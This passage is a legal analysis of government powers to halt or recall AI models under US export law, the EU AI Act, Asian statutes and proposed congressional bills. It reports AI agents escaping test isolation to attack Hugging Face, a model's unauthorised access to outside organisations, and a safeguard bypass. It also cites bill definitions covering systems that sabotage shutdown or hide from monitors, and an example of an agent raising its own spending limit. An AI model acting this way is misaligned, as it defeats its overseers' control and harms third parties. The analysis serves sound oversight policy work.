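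Commerce's power over the weights is therefore fairly solid, but its claim over ordinary use by every foreigner is weak. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible the day before the letter became public, and the lawyers who have since examined its two grounds are more doubtful. Their doubts may matter less than they should to a developer facing what Lutnick called "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The threat also outlasted the June order. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* points out both this condition and the one about Anthropic's commitments, so Anthropic could receive another letter even if it kept every promise.

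### Other federal powers and a state lawsuit

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly meant to increase supply. It lets the president require companies to fill defence orders first, and it lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. A president could use it to claim a developer's computing power, or to demand information, as the Biden administration did in 2023 for large training runs. Reserving a model for approved users might count as allocation. But before controlling general civilian distribution of a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. A dangerous hosted model presents nearly the opposite problem, because so many people can use it at once.

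The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions involving property in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency. The Treasury has used it to forbid some cloud services to Russia, so it covers remote services more easily than export law does. Harvard Law Review nevertheless considers it a weaker basis for the June order. Under the Berman Amendment, the president cannot use the Act to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. An existing emergency order on communications technology does not help much either, because its drafters aimed it at imports.

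Section 4817, Lutnick's first ground, forbids the Secretary to control technology described in section 1702(b), which contains the Berman Amendment. Harvard Law Review is therefore too generous to that ground when it describes the amendment as a limit that the export regulations lack. If Fable's answers are informational materials, an objection based on the amendment could apply to the June letter too.

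Consumer-protection law can stop Americans from using an American model, which emergency powers over foreign transactions and export control cannot do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC was investigating possible violations by Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, Axios reported that the commission also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

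The FTC cannot halt a model with a subpoena. It would need to win its own administrative case or persuade a federal judge to grant an injunction. It would have to show that the developer had misled customers, or that its conduct was likely to cause them substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that outweighed the benefits. The commission could act before a disaster happened, but it would have difficulty winning a case against a developer that had described its model's dangers honestly and whose model had not yet hurt anyone.

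States can also sue developers. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez says that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

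Suits of this kind can lead to financial penalties, an injunction or both, but only an injunction would work as a stop order. A judge could in principle word one to cover internal testing, where this attack began and where an export rule about foreigners is least useful. But lawsuits are slow. California sued four months after the attack, whereas Anthropic lost its models within hours of the first telephone call.

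### What the state AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois each have a law written for frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, compares the three and finds that their core requirements are much the same. A developer must assess whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe, adopt measures to reduce that risk and publish a safety framework describing these steps. The thresholds for catastrophe are high, at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, depending on the law.

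California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report such an incident. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the only one of the three laws to require independent audits, which will begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026). California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

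None of these laws lets an official halt a model. CSIS found that the shutdown duty in California's vetoed SB 1047 was one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and that legislators in all three states left it out of their later bills. The nearest substitute is the developer's own published framework. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its framework, so a company that had promised to withdraw a model under certain conditions would have some reason to do so. But the company writes those conditions itself and can keep them vague.

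State officials may still learn of a danger before federal officials do. An incident report that reached New York within three days could prompt a lawsuit there or a call to the Commerce Department, but the reporting law itself would not stop the model from running.

### Requests without legal force

The White House considered a stricter approach before settling on voluntary cooperation. After Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of a possible executive order that would allow models to be released only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. President Trump signed a much milder order on 2 June.

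Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of hacking ability. Developers can choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and whether to work with officials to select those partners. Agencies had 60 days to design this arrangement, so it was not yet due when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on the tenth day.

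Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because it governs only how officials may read section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. Lutnick could therefore impose a licence requirement under export law without contradicting the order's text, though he plainly departed from its approach. Anthropic could not have sued to enforce section 3(c), because section 5 also rules out any enforceable rights against the government.

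At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The order itself has no penalty for refusing, but Kessler was referring to powers outside the order that could serve as one.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026. The agreements let the centre examine models before release. They provide evidence and can put pressure on a developer, as they did on OpenAI over GPT-5.6, but they include no power to block a launch.

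The September 2026 accord between the leading laboratories is even less binding. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay proposing evaluators embedded in the companies and coordinated checkpoints as models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman committed his company to accepting the evaluators. Perez points out that these proposals concern the pace of development and do not cover how to stop a system already in operation. The government also could not enforce an endorsement if a company withdraws it.

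In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (relayed by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026). The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their reply on 5 December, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

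Export law would give the government only part of what the NSA reportedly wanted. The Commerce Department already controls exports of some encryption software, and it could try to require a licence before either company sent attack code to a foreigner. It could not use that requirement to stop American researchers from continuing the work in the United States.

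## Powers to withdraw a model in the EU and other countries

The AI Act, an EU regulation from 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, or to limit its supply. No American official has this power. It took effect on 2 August 2026, and by early December no use of it had become public.

### From an alert to a recall

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of significant harm across the EU that is specific to the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, hacking and loss of human control as examples. Developers of these models, whom the Act calls "providers", must assess and reduce these risks.

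The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the office to a danger. The office also runs reporting channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model.

*Article 91* then lets the European Commission demand the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to do so. The Commission must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for misleading answers. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, with outside experts if it wishes.

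Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to make three kinds of request "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may ask a provider to comply with its ordinary duties. It may ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It may also ask the provider to restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

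A recall is the harshest request available under Article 93, yet it has the loosest written test because the article does not make it depend on an evaluation. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, may narrow that test because it presents withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce a provider's obligations. A provider that had met every obligation could argue that the Commission had nothing to enforce, however dangerous its model was. It would probably struggle to win that argument, because reducing systemic risk is itself one of the obligations.

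Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave Anthropic no such assurance in June.

Article 93 provides only for requests, but a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If Larch, the imaginary company that makes Heron, had a turnover of €10 billion, it would risk a fine of up to €300 million.

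Article 93 does not let officials switch a model off themselves, and it applies only to providers. If Larch could not enter the cloud accounts where a copy of Heron was running, the Commission could not use Article 93 to order the cloud company to act.

Article 93 sets no minimum notice period, and the dialogue is optional, so the Commission could in principle move quickly. But it has signalled a slower approach in its published guidance, where it calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers if those are not enough.

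### Withdrawing something that nobody holds

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal as any measure meant to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall, in a passage Perez quotes, as a measure aimed at returning a system to its provider or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of one already supplied. Both definitions concern AI systems, which are finished products, whereas Article 93 concerns models, so the Commission would have to apply the definitions by analogy.

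Recall fits a hosted model fairly well, because Larch can disable its customers' use of Heron by closing their accounts. Withdrawal is harder to apply, because it depends on what counts as making a model available. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines this as supplying the model commercially to be used or distributed in the EU, even if customers pay nothing. If Larch supplies Heron again each time a subscriber sends a question, a withdrawal also ends existing subscribers' access, and a recall adds nothing. If Larch supplies it once, when the customer signs up, existing subscribers keep Heron until a recall. The second reading gives withdrawal and recall different effects, but the Commission could avoid the dispute by requesting both.

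Either measure would apply to the EU market, so Larch could sort its users by location. It would not need to know their nationality, as Anthropic did under Lutnick's order. A French engineer in Boston could keep using Heron, while an American might lose access when visiting Paris.

A withdrawal or recall probably would not cover Larch's internal use of Heron, because a company that uses its own model is not supplying it to a market. Neither measure clearly covers the weights on Larch's servers. The Commission might be able to require better security for the weights as a way of reducing risk, but a recall alone would not remove them from the servers.

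### What the Commission has done since August

The EU amended the AI Act shortly before enforcement began. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. The amendments did not change Article 93. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks amended passages, and Article 93 has none.

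Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people, or AI, from stealing a model. It also asked what access outside evaluators have and how developers monitor use after release. She did not name the companies.

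The Commission publicly mentioned its strongest power on 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, based on an AFP dispatch).

In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. One request concerned the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the other an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

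Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The doubt is reasonable if the model was not yet on the European market, but weaker if the developer already sold it there, because its behavior in the test would be evidence about the risks of a product in use.

The Commission was still requesting information from the two companies in late November, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. In an open letter, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the Commission to go further if necessary, from evaluations up to market removal and fines.

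The letter also objected that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for more capacity to check their claims. When enforcement began, the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With so few staff, the Commission may depend on a developer's own account when it decides whether to ask for a recall.

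### High-risk systems and the code of practice

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring. Suppose a bank buys a loan-scoring system built on Heron. The provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it at the bank can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the rules, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The bank must suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could create a risk.

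National authorities supervise these systems. An authority that finds a risk can give the operator up to 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall the system, and can act itself if the operator does not. It can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Article 93 does not expressly allow this for models. Perez notes that no authority can order anyone to press the stop button. If the national authority removed the loan-scoring system, Heron would keep running everywhere else.

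The stop button is not yet compulsory because the amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For now, the Commission's power over general-purpose models is more useful.

Some developers have also made withdrawal commitments by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. The code was published in July 2025, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that does not find a model's systemic risks acceptable must keep it off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary".

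The code goes further on withdrawal than some signatories' own policies. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, has no provision for stopping a model already in service, but Google accepted one by signing the code. However, each signatory decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. The commitments have some legal weight because the Commission must take them into account when it sets a fine. But the Commission would still need Article 93 to overrule a developer that judged its own model safe.

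### Seven binding provisions out of forty

To find out how common such powers are, Perez collected forty laws, international instruments, technical standards and company frameworks whose main purpose is to govern AI. He left out laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only ban certain outputs. He counted a provision if it let an authority order a halt, required a company to carry one out, or required a system to be able to stop. He did not count provisions for cutting off a single user.

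Seven instruments passed: the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian provision is narrow. It requires the provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours if the licensee alters the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made.

The figure of seven in forty makes stop provisions look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts as separate entries, and another twelve are international instruments, standards or company pledges, most of which could not bind a developer. Counting the chatbot laws as one entry and removing those twelve gives seven in sixteen. The survey also excludes general powers such as export control, so it does not cover the law that Lutnick used to stop Fable 5.

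More importantly, Perez finds that none of the provisions specifies the order in which to stop the connected parts of an AI agent, or who may authorise a return to service and on what evidence. Perez also finds that the EU's rules require companies to notify one another about a dangerous system, but don't require anyone to confirm that it has stopped running. Only one of the Chinese measures requires a company to keep records when it stops a service.

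Most of the provisions also depend on the company's own judgement or on proof that it broke a rule. Perez finds only two risk-based triggers independent of the company, one in South Korea and one in Vietnam. He could have added the EU's test of "serious and substantiated concern", which follows from the Commission's own evaluation. However, Article 93 links that test to reducing a risk rather than to a recall.

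### China, South Korea, Vietnam and the United Kingdom

China's powers to stop AI apply to services and exist mainly to control information. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the cause, for example by retraining the model. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem or if the circumstances are serious.

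A second set of Chinese measures, in force since July 2026, covers AI services that imitate human interaction. A provider that discovers a "major security threat" must limit the service's functions or stop offering it. Regulators can order a service to stop in serious cases, or after a provider refuses to correct a violation. Fines are 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in ordinary cases and up to 200,000 if the violation harms people's lives or health. Losing the service would usually cost a large company far more. Neither set of measures lets regulators stop the use of the underlying model, so a developer could comply with an order by closing a chatbot and still use the model internally.

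South Korea has the most direct emergency power of the three. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science ministry can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might ask for a shutdown that the company has no ready way to carry out. The law also doesn't specify which agency should act, and Perez doubts that a power spread across agencies could work in a real emergency.

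The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not close that gap. It lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation, but only after an investigation. It mentions the emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. The authorities can also require a suspension or recall, but only after such an incident. They don't have to wait for the company to fail to act first.

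Vietnam's authorities must wait for something to go wrong before they can stop a new system, but they can act earlier on systems that were already operating when the law took effect. During a transitional period of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, they can order a suspension or a permanent stop if they determine that one of these older systems poses a risk of serious harm.

The United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and India had no binding AI statutes as of July 2026, according to Perez. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the government had no AI law that would have let it act on the results. To take a model offline, it would have had to find a power in another law or ask the developer to cooperate.

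## Stop powers proposed in Congress

A Senate subcommittee heard testimony in September 2023 that the government might have no clear way to stop a dangerous AI model, according to the findings of a later bill. That bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have set up a federal office to evaluate models for national-security risks and would have banned developers from deploying risky ones, according to AGORA's summary (2024). Senators introduced it two weeks before Congress's two-year term ended, so it soon lapsed.

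The subject became more urgent after the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Rasser (2026) argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no standard process for judging a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies, so it falls back on emergency export controls and private pressure. On 23 July, the day his essay appeared, House members introduced two bills that would create a stop power. The AI Kill Switch Act mainly covers AI systems that escape human control. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also covers misuse by people, and it would let the government act before anything has gone wrong.

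| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened, outside testing | A present or impending risk of a catastrophe |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| What the official can order | Proportionate action, such as stopping inference, ending user access or shutting the system down | Suspension or restriction of development, deployment or internal use, in whole or in part |
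| How long it lasts | No limit | 45 days at most for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable |
| How the developer can object | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Hearing, if requested within 10 days; court review once there is a final order |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; 10 years in prison if wilful |

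Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote a bill to give the government what his office called "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The bill would require companies to build an off switch and let an official order them to use it.

The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the off-switch rule. Companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have to take into account the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure.

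The earlier template for this duty is California's vetoed SB 1047, which also covered training runs. Lieu's list does not mention training runs, but it does cover internal use, because a company engineer who queries the model is running inference.

An official could give an order only after a "covered incident", and the AI Kill Switch Act defines four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
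- A system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system's conduct, which its developer or operator did not intend, kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last of these requires no harm. If an airline's booking agent, built on Larch's model Heron, raised its own spending limit without permission, that would qualify under the bill's wording, which includes changing operational rules without authorisation as an example. The main protection against overreaction is that any action the Secretary orders must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

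The bill limits the Secretary's power much more in cases of human misuse. If a terrorist used Heron to design a pathogen, the Secretary probably could not act until the deaths or damage reached the bill's thresholds. Strong evidence of a coming attack would not be enough, because the incident must already have occurred.

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA would also update the bill's definitions each year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement.

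A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, warn operators and users where practicable, and then confirm to the department that it had complied. The department would have to verify this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or some other forensic review.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't require it to wait for the Secretary's answer first. The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one.

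Breaking other parts of the law, such as the duty to maintain an off switch, could cost up to $2 million a day, compared with $20 million for defying an order. The department must give notice and offer a hearing before it imposes either fine. If Larch earned $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, the maximum fine for defying an order would equal nearly three-quarters of its daily revenue.

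The bill's definition of a covered company may exempt the newest models, which Lieu presumably did not intend. The $500 million in revenue that brings a company under the bill must have come "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If each model counts as a separate technology, a model released this year has no revenue from last year, and the Secretary could not stop it until January at the earliest. The Secretary could fix this when updating the definitions, or a court might treat a company's successive models as one technology. A clearer text would count the company's revenue from all its models.

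### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are the FRONTIER Act's main authors. Obernolte introduced it with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of the bill concerns safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. Section 8 contains the emergency power, which the Foundation for American Innovation, in a favourable analysis, calls unique.

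The Commerce Secretary could use the stop power in Section 8 against any company that has trained or started to train a frontier model. The bill's test for such a model is more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office. Section 8 has no revenue threshold, so it would cover a start-up, or a laboratory that had never sold anything.

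The Secretary must find that developing, deploying or internally using the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute materially to it by giving help that is not publicly available with a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

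*Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the emergency power applies only at this high level of harm. The bill's timing requirement is looser. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of the harm. The risk therefore has to exist now, but the disaster could be a long way off. A judge might still apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent", though courts usually follow definitions written into a law.

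The Secretary would not have to weigh the model's benefits against that risk, though the bill requires independent verification organisations to do so. These are government-licensed private evaluators, which a developer must hire if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary can also act without a referral.

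#### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary would have to start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the risk is too urgent. A final order would require a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. If Commerce has published methods for assessing such risks, it would have to apply them and include the results in the finding.

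Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on Larch on 1 March. Larch would have until 11 March to request a hearing. At the hearing, Commerce would have to show Larch the information it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. If Larch requested the hearing on 11 March, the Secretary would have until 10 April to decide. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April unless a final order had replaced it. A final order issued on 15 April would last until 14 July, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding each time.

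Larch could not challenge the provisional order in court until there was a final order, unless it argued that the law was unconstitutional. It would then have to sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and the order would remain in force unless that court suspended it. If the provisional order lapsed, no court would review whether the Secretary had good grounds for it. However, the Secretary could not issue another one on the same facts.

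Every order must set a timeline for compliance and state the criteria for lifting it. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must describe how. The Secretary must lift the order once those criteria are met or the danger has passed. A developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

#### What an order could cover

An order could stop everything or apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access. It could also depend on safeguards. For example, the Secretary could forbid Larch to let Heron write attack code, or suspend Heron until Larch installed a particular filter.

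The order would automatically apply to modified versions of the model. It would also apply to any new model whose training relied substantially on the old one's outputs or weights, so Larch could not avoid the order by releasing a slightly altered Heron under another name. The order would also bind affiliates and anyone else who knew of it and helped the developer break it. That would probably include a cloud company that kept serving Heron after receiving a copy of the order. It is less clear whether the order would cover the electricity company if the company kept using its own disconnected copy without Larch's help.

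The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order without having to show that disobedience would cause irreparable harm. The $10 million maximum applies to each violation on each day, so a company that broke several parts of an order at once could owe more than Lieu's bill would allow. An executive who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison, a penalty Lieu's bill does not include.

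### Access, other uses and weights

Neither bill sets out all four duties that would completely contain Heron: suspending commercial access, stopping all other uses, freezing transfers of the weights and securing existing copies.

Both bills provide for the first. The FRONTIER Act also clearly covers the second, because the Secretary can suspend "development, deployment, or internal use". Commerce could therefore stop Larch's engineers from using Heron to write code and from training it further. Under Lieu's bill, an order to stop inference would end the coding but might not stop further training. The bill also allows an order to "shut down" the system, but does not define the phrase.

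Both bills are weakest on model weights. The FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A suspension of deployment would therefore stop Larch from delivering Heron's weights to a third cloud company that planned to sell access. But the definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so to stop a transfer to a research contractor, the Secretary would have to restrict development as well. Moving a copy between two of Larch's own data centres might not count as any of the three activities.

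The bill's definition of a catastrophic risk includes risks from the "storage" of a model, but section 8 does not list storage among the activities that the Secretary may restrict. The Secretary could partly get around this by banning use of Heron until Larch had installed better security. But Larch could obey that order by no longer using Heron, and still leave the weights on a poorly protected server.

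The bill would also require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover how they protect weights from theft. This requirement would apply even without an emergency, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But each developer would write its own framework, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department.

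Lieu's bill requires a company to preserve weights after an order, which prevents their destruction but not their theft or transfer. The Secretary might still try to impose a freeze, because proportionate action under the bill "may include" four listed steps but is not limited to them. The Secretary's argument would be strongest if a model had gained unauthorised access to its own weights, which is one of the bill's examples of a loss of control. Larch could answer that all four steps concern use of the system, and that Congress would have mentioned copying if it had meant to cover it.

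One added sentence in section 8 could remove most of this doubt, by letting the Secretary restrict the storage, copying and transfer of weights.

### The June order under each bill

Under Lieu's bill, Homeland Security could not have ordered Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The bypass that prompted the order was not a covered incident, because neither model had escaped control and officials did not point to deaths or damage. Lieu cited the government's actions against Anthropic and OpenAI as a reason for his bill, but the bill would not have authorized either action. It also would not have prevented the June order, because it leaves export controls unchanged.

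The FRONTIER Act would have given Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a much better legal basis. He could have issued a provisional order on 12 June after making a preliminary determination that Fable might help someone build a cyber weapon capable of $1 billion in damage. The evidence for such a finding appears weak, since the reported bypass had exposed minor flaws and, in one case, produced code to exploit one.

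The bill could support or undermine Anthropic's main defence, which was that other public models could do the same things. One of the bill's tests is whether a model gives help that is "not publicly available", and Anthropic could have argued that anyone could get the same help from GPT-5.5. But the bill excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere only if they can find it in "a source other than a foundation model". This suggests that the bill is meant to stop one developer from excusing its model by pointing to another's. Anthropic's argument that the flaws were already known would have been safer, provided that security researchers had published them.

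A FRONTIER order could have avoided the nationality problem that led Anthropic to cut off everyone. Lutnick could have openly stopped all use, including by Americans, restricted access to a list of approved customers, or suspended Fable until Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the bypass. Any of these would have been closer to what officials wanted than a licensing rule for foreigners.

Anthropic would also have received more information, because Lutnick would have had to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity" and state the conditions for lifting the order. He would have had to send the order to four congressional committees by 15 June, three days before House members wrote to ask him about his legal basis. The public might still have learned of the order only from the press, since the bill requires publication of final orders but not provisional ones.

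The outcome might have been the same, however. A provisional order served on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, and Lutnick lifted the actual order on 30 June, so Anthropic would have had no chance to challenge his reasons in court.

The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An action on that ground under another law would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. But Lutnick's letter cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and Commerce could argue that it can still send such letters because this is a different ground. Anthropic would reply that fear of catastrophic hacking was a substantial part of the reason for the letter, which is all the bill requires. A court would have to decide who was right, so the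 clause would reduce the use of export controls against AI models but might not end it.

### The July attack under each bill

Lieu also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but his bill might not cover that either. It excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Homeland Security would have a good argument that this was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole attack took place during a test.

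If the department won that argument, the attack would count as a loss of control whatever the damage, because the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended. The department could then have ordered OpenAI to stop all inference on the model involved, including in its own laboratories. This assumes that OpenAI was already selling the model, because the bill covers only companies that make the system in question available to others. A short amendment could close both gaps by covering unreleased models and any test that affects an outsider's computers.

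The FRONTIER Act avoids both gaps because it covers development and internal use, and its definition of catastrophic risk makes no exception for tests. The Secretary would have had difficulty proving the scale of harm. Because Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, he would have had to show that a similar escape could foreseeably cause a billion dollars of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. He might have persuaded a hearing officer by pointing to the number of agents involved, but OpenAI could have answered that an attack on this target fell far short of that level of harm.

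If the Secretary had made that case, he could have chosen a narrow remedy, such as forbidding OpenAI to run groups of agents until it had isolated them from the internet. That would have dealt with the cause of the attack without affecting any customer.

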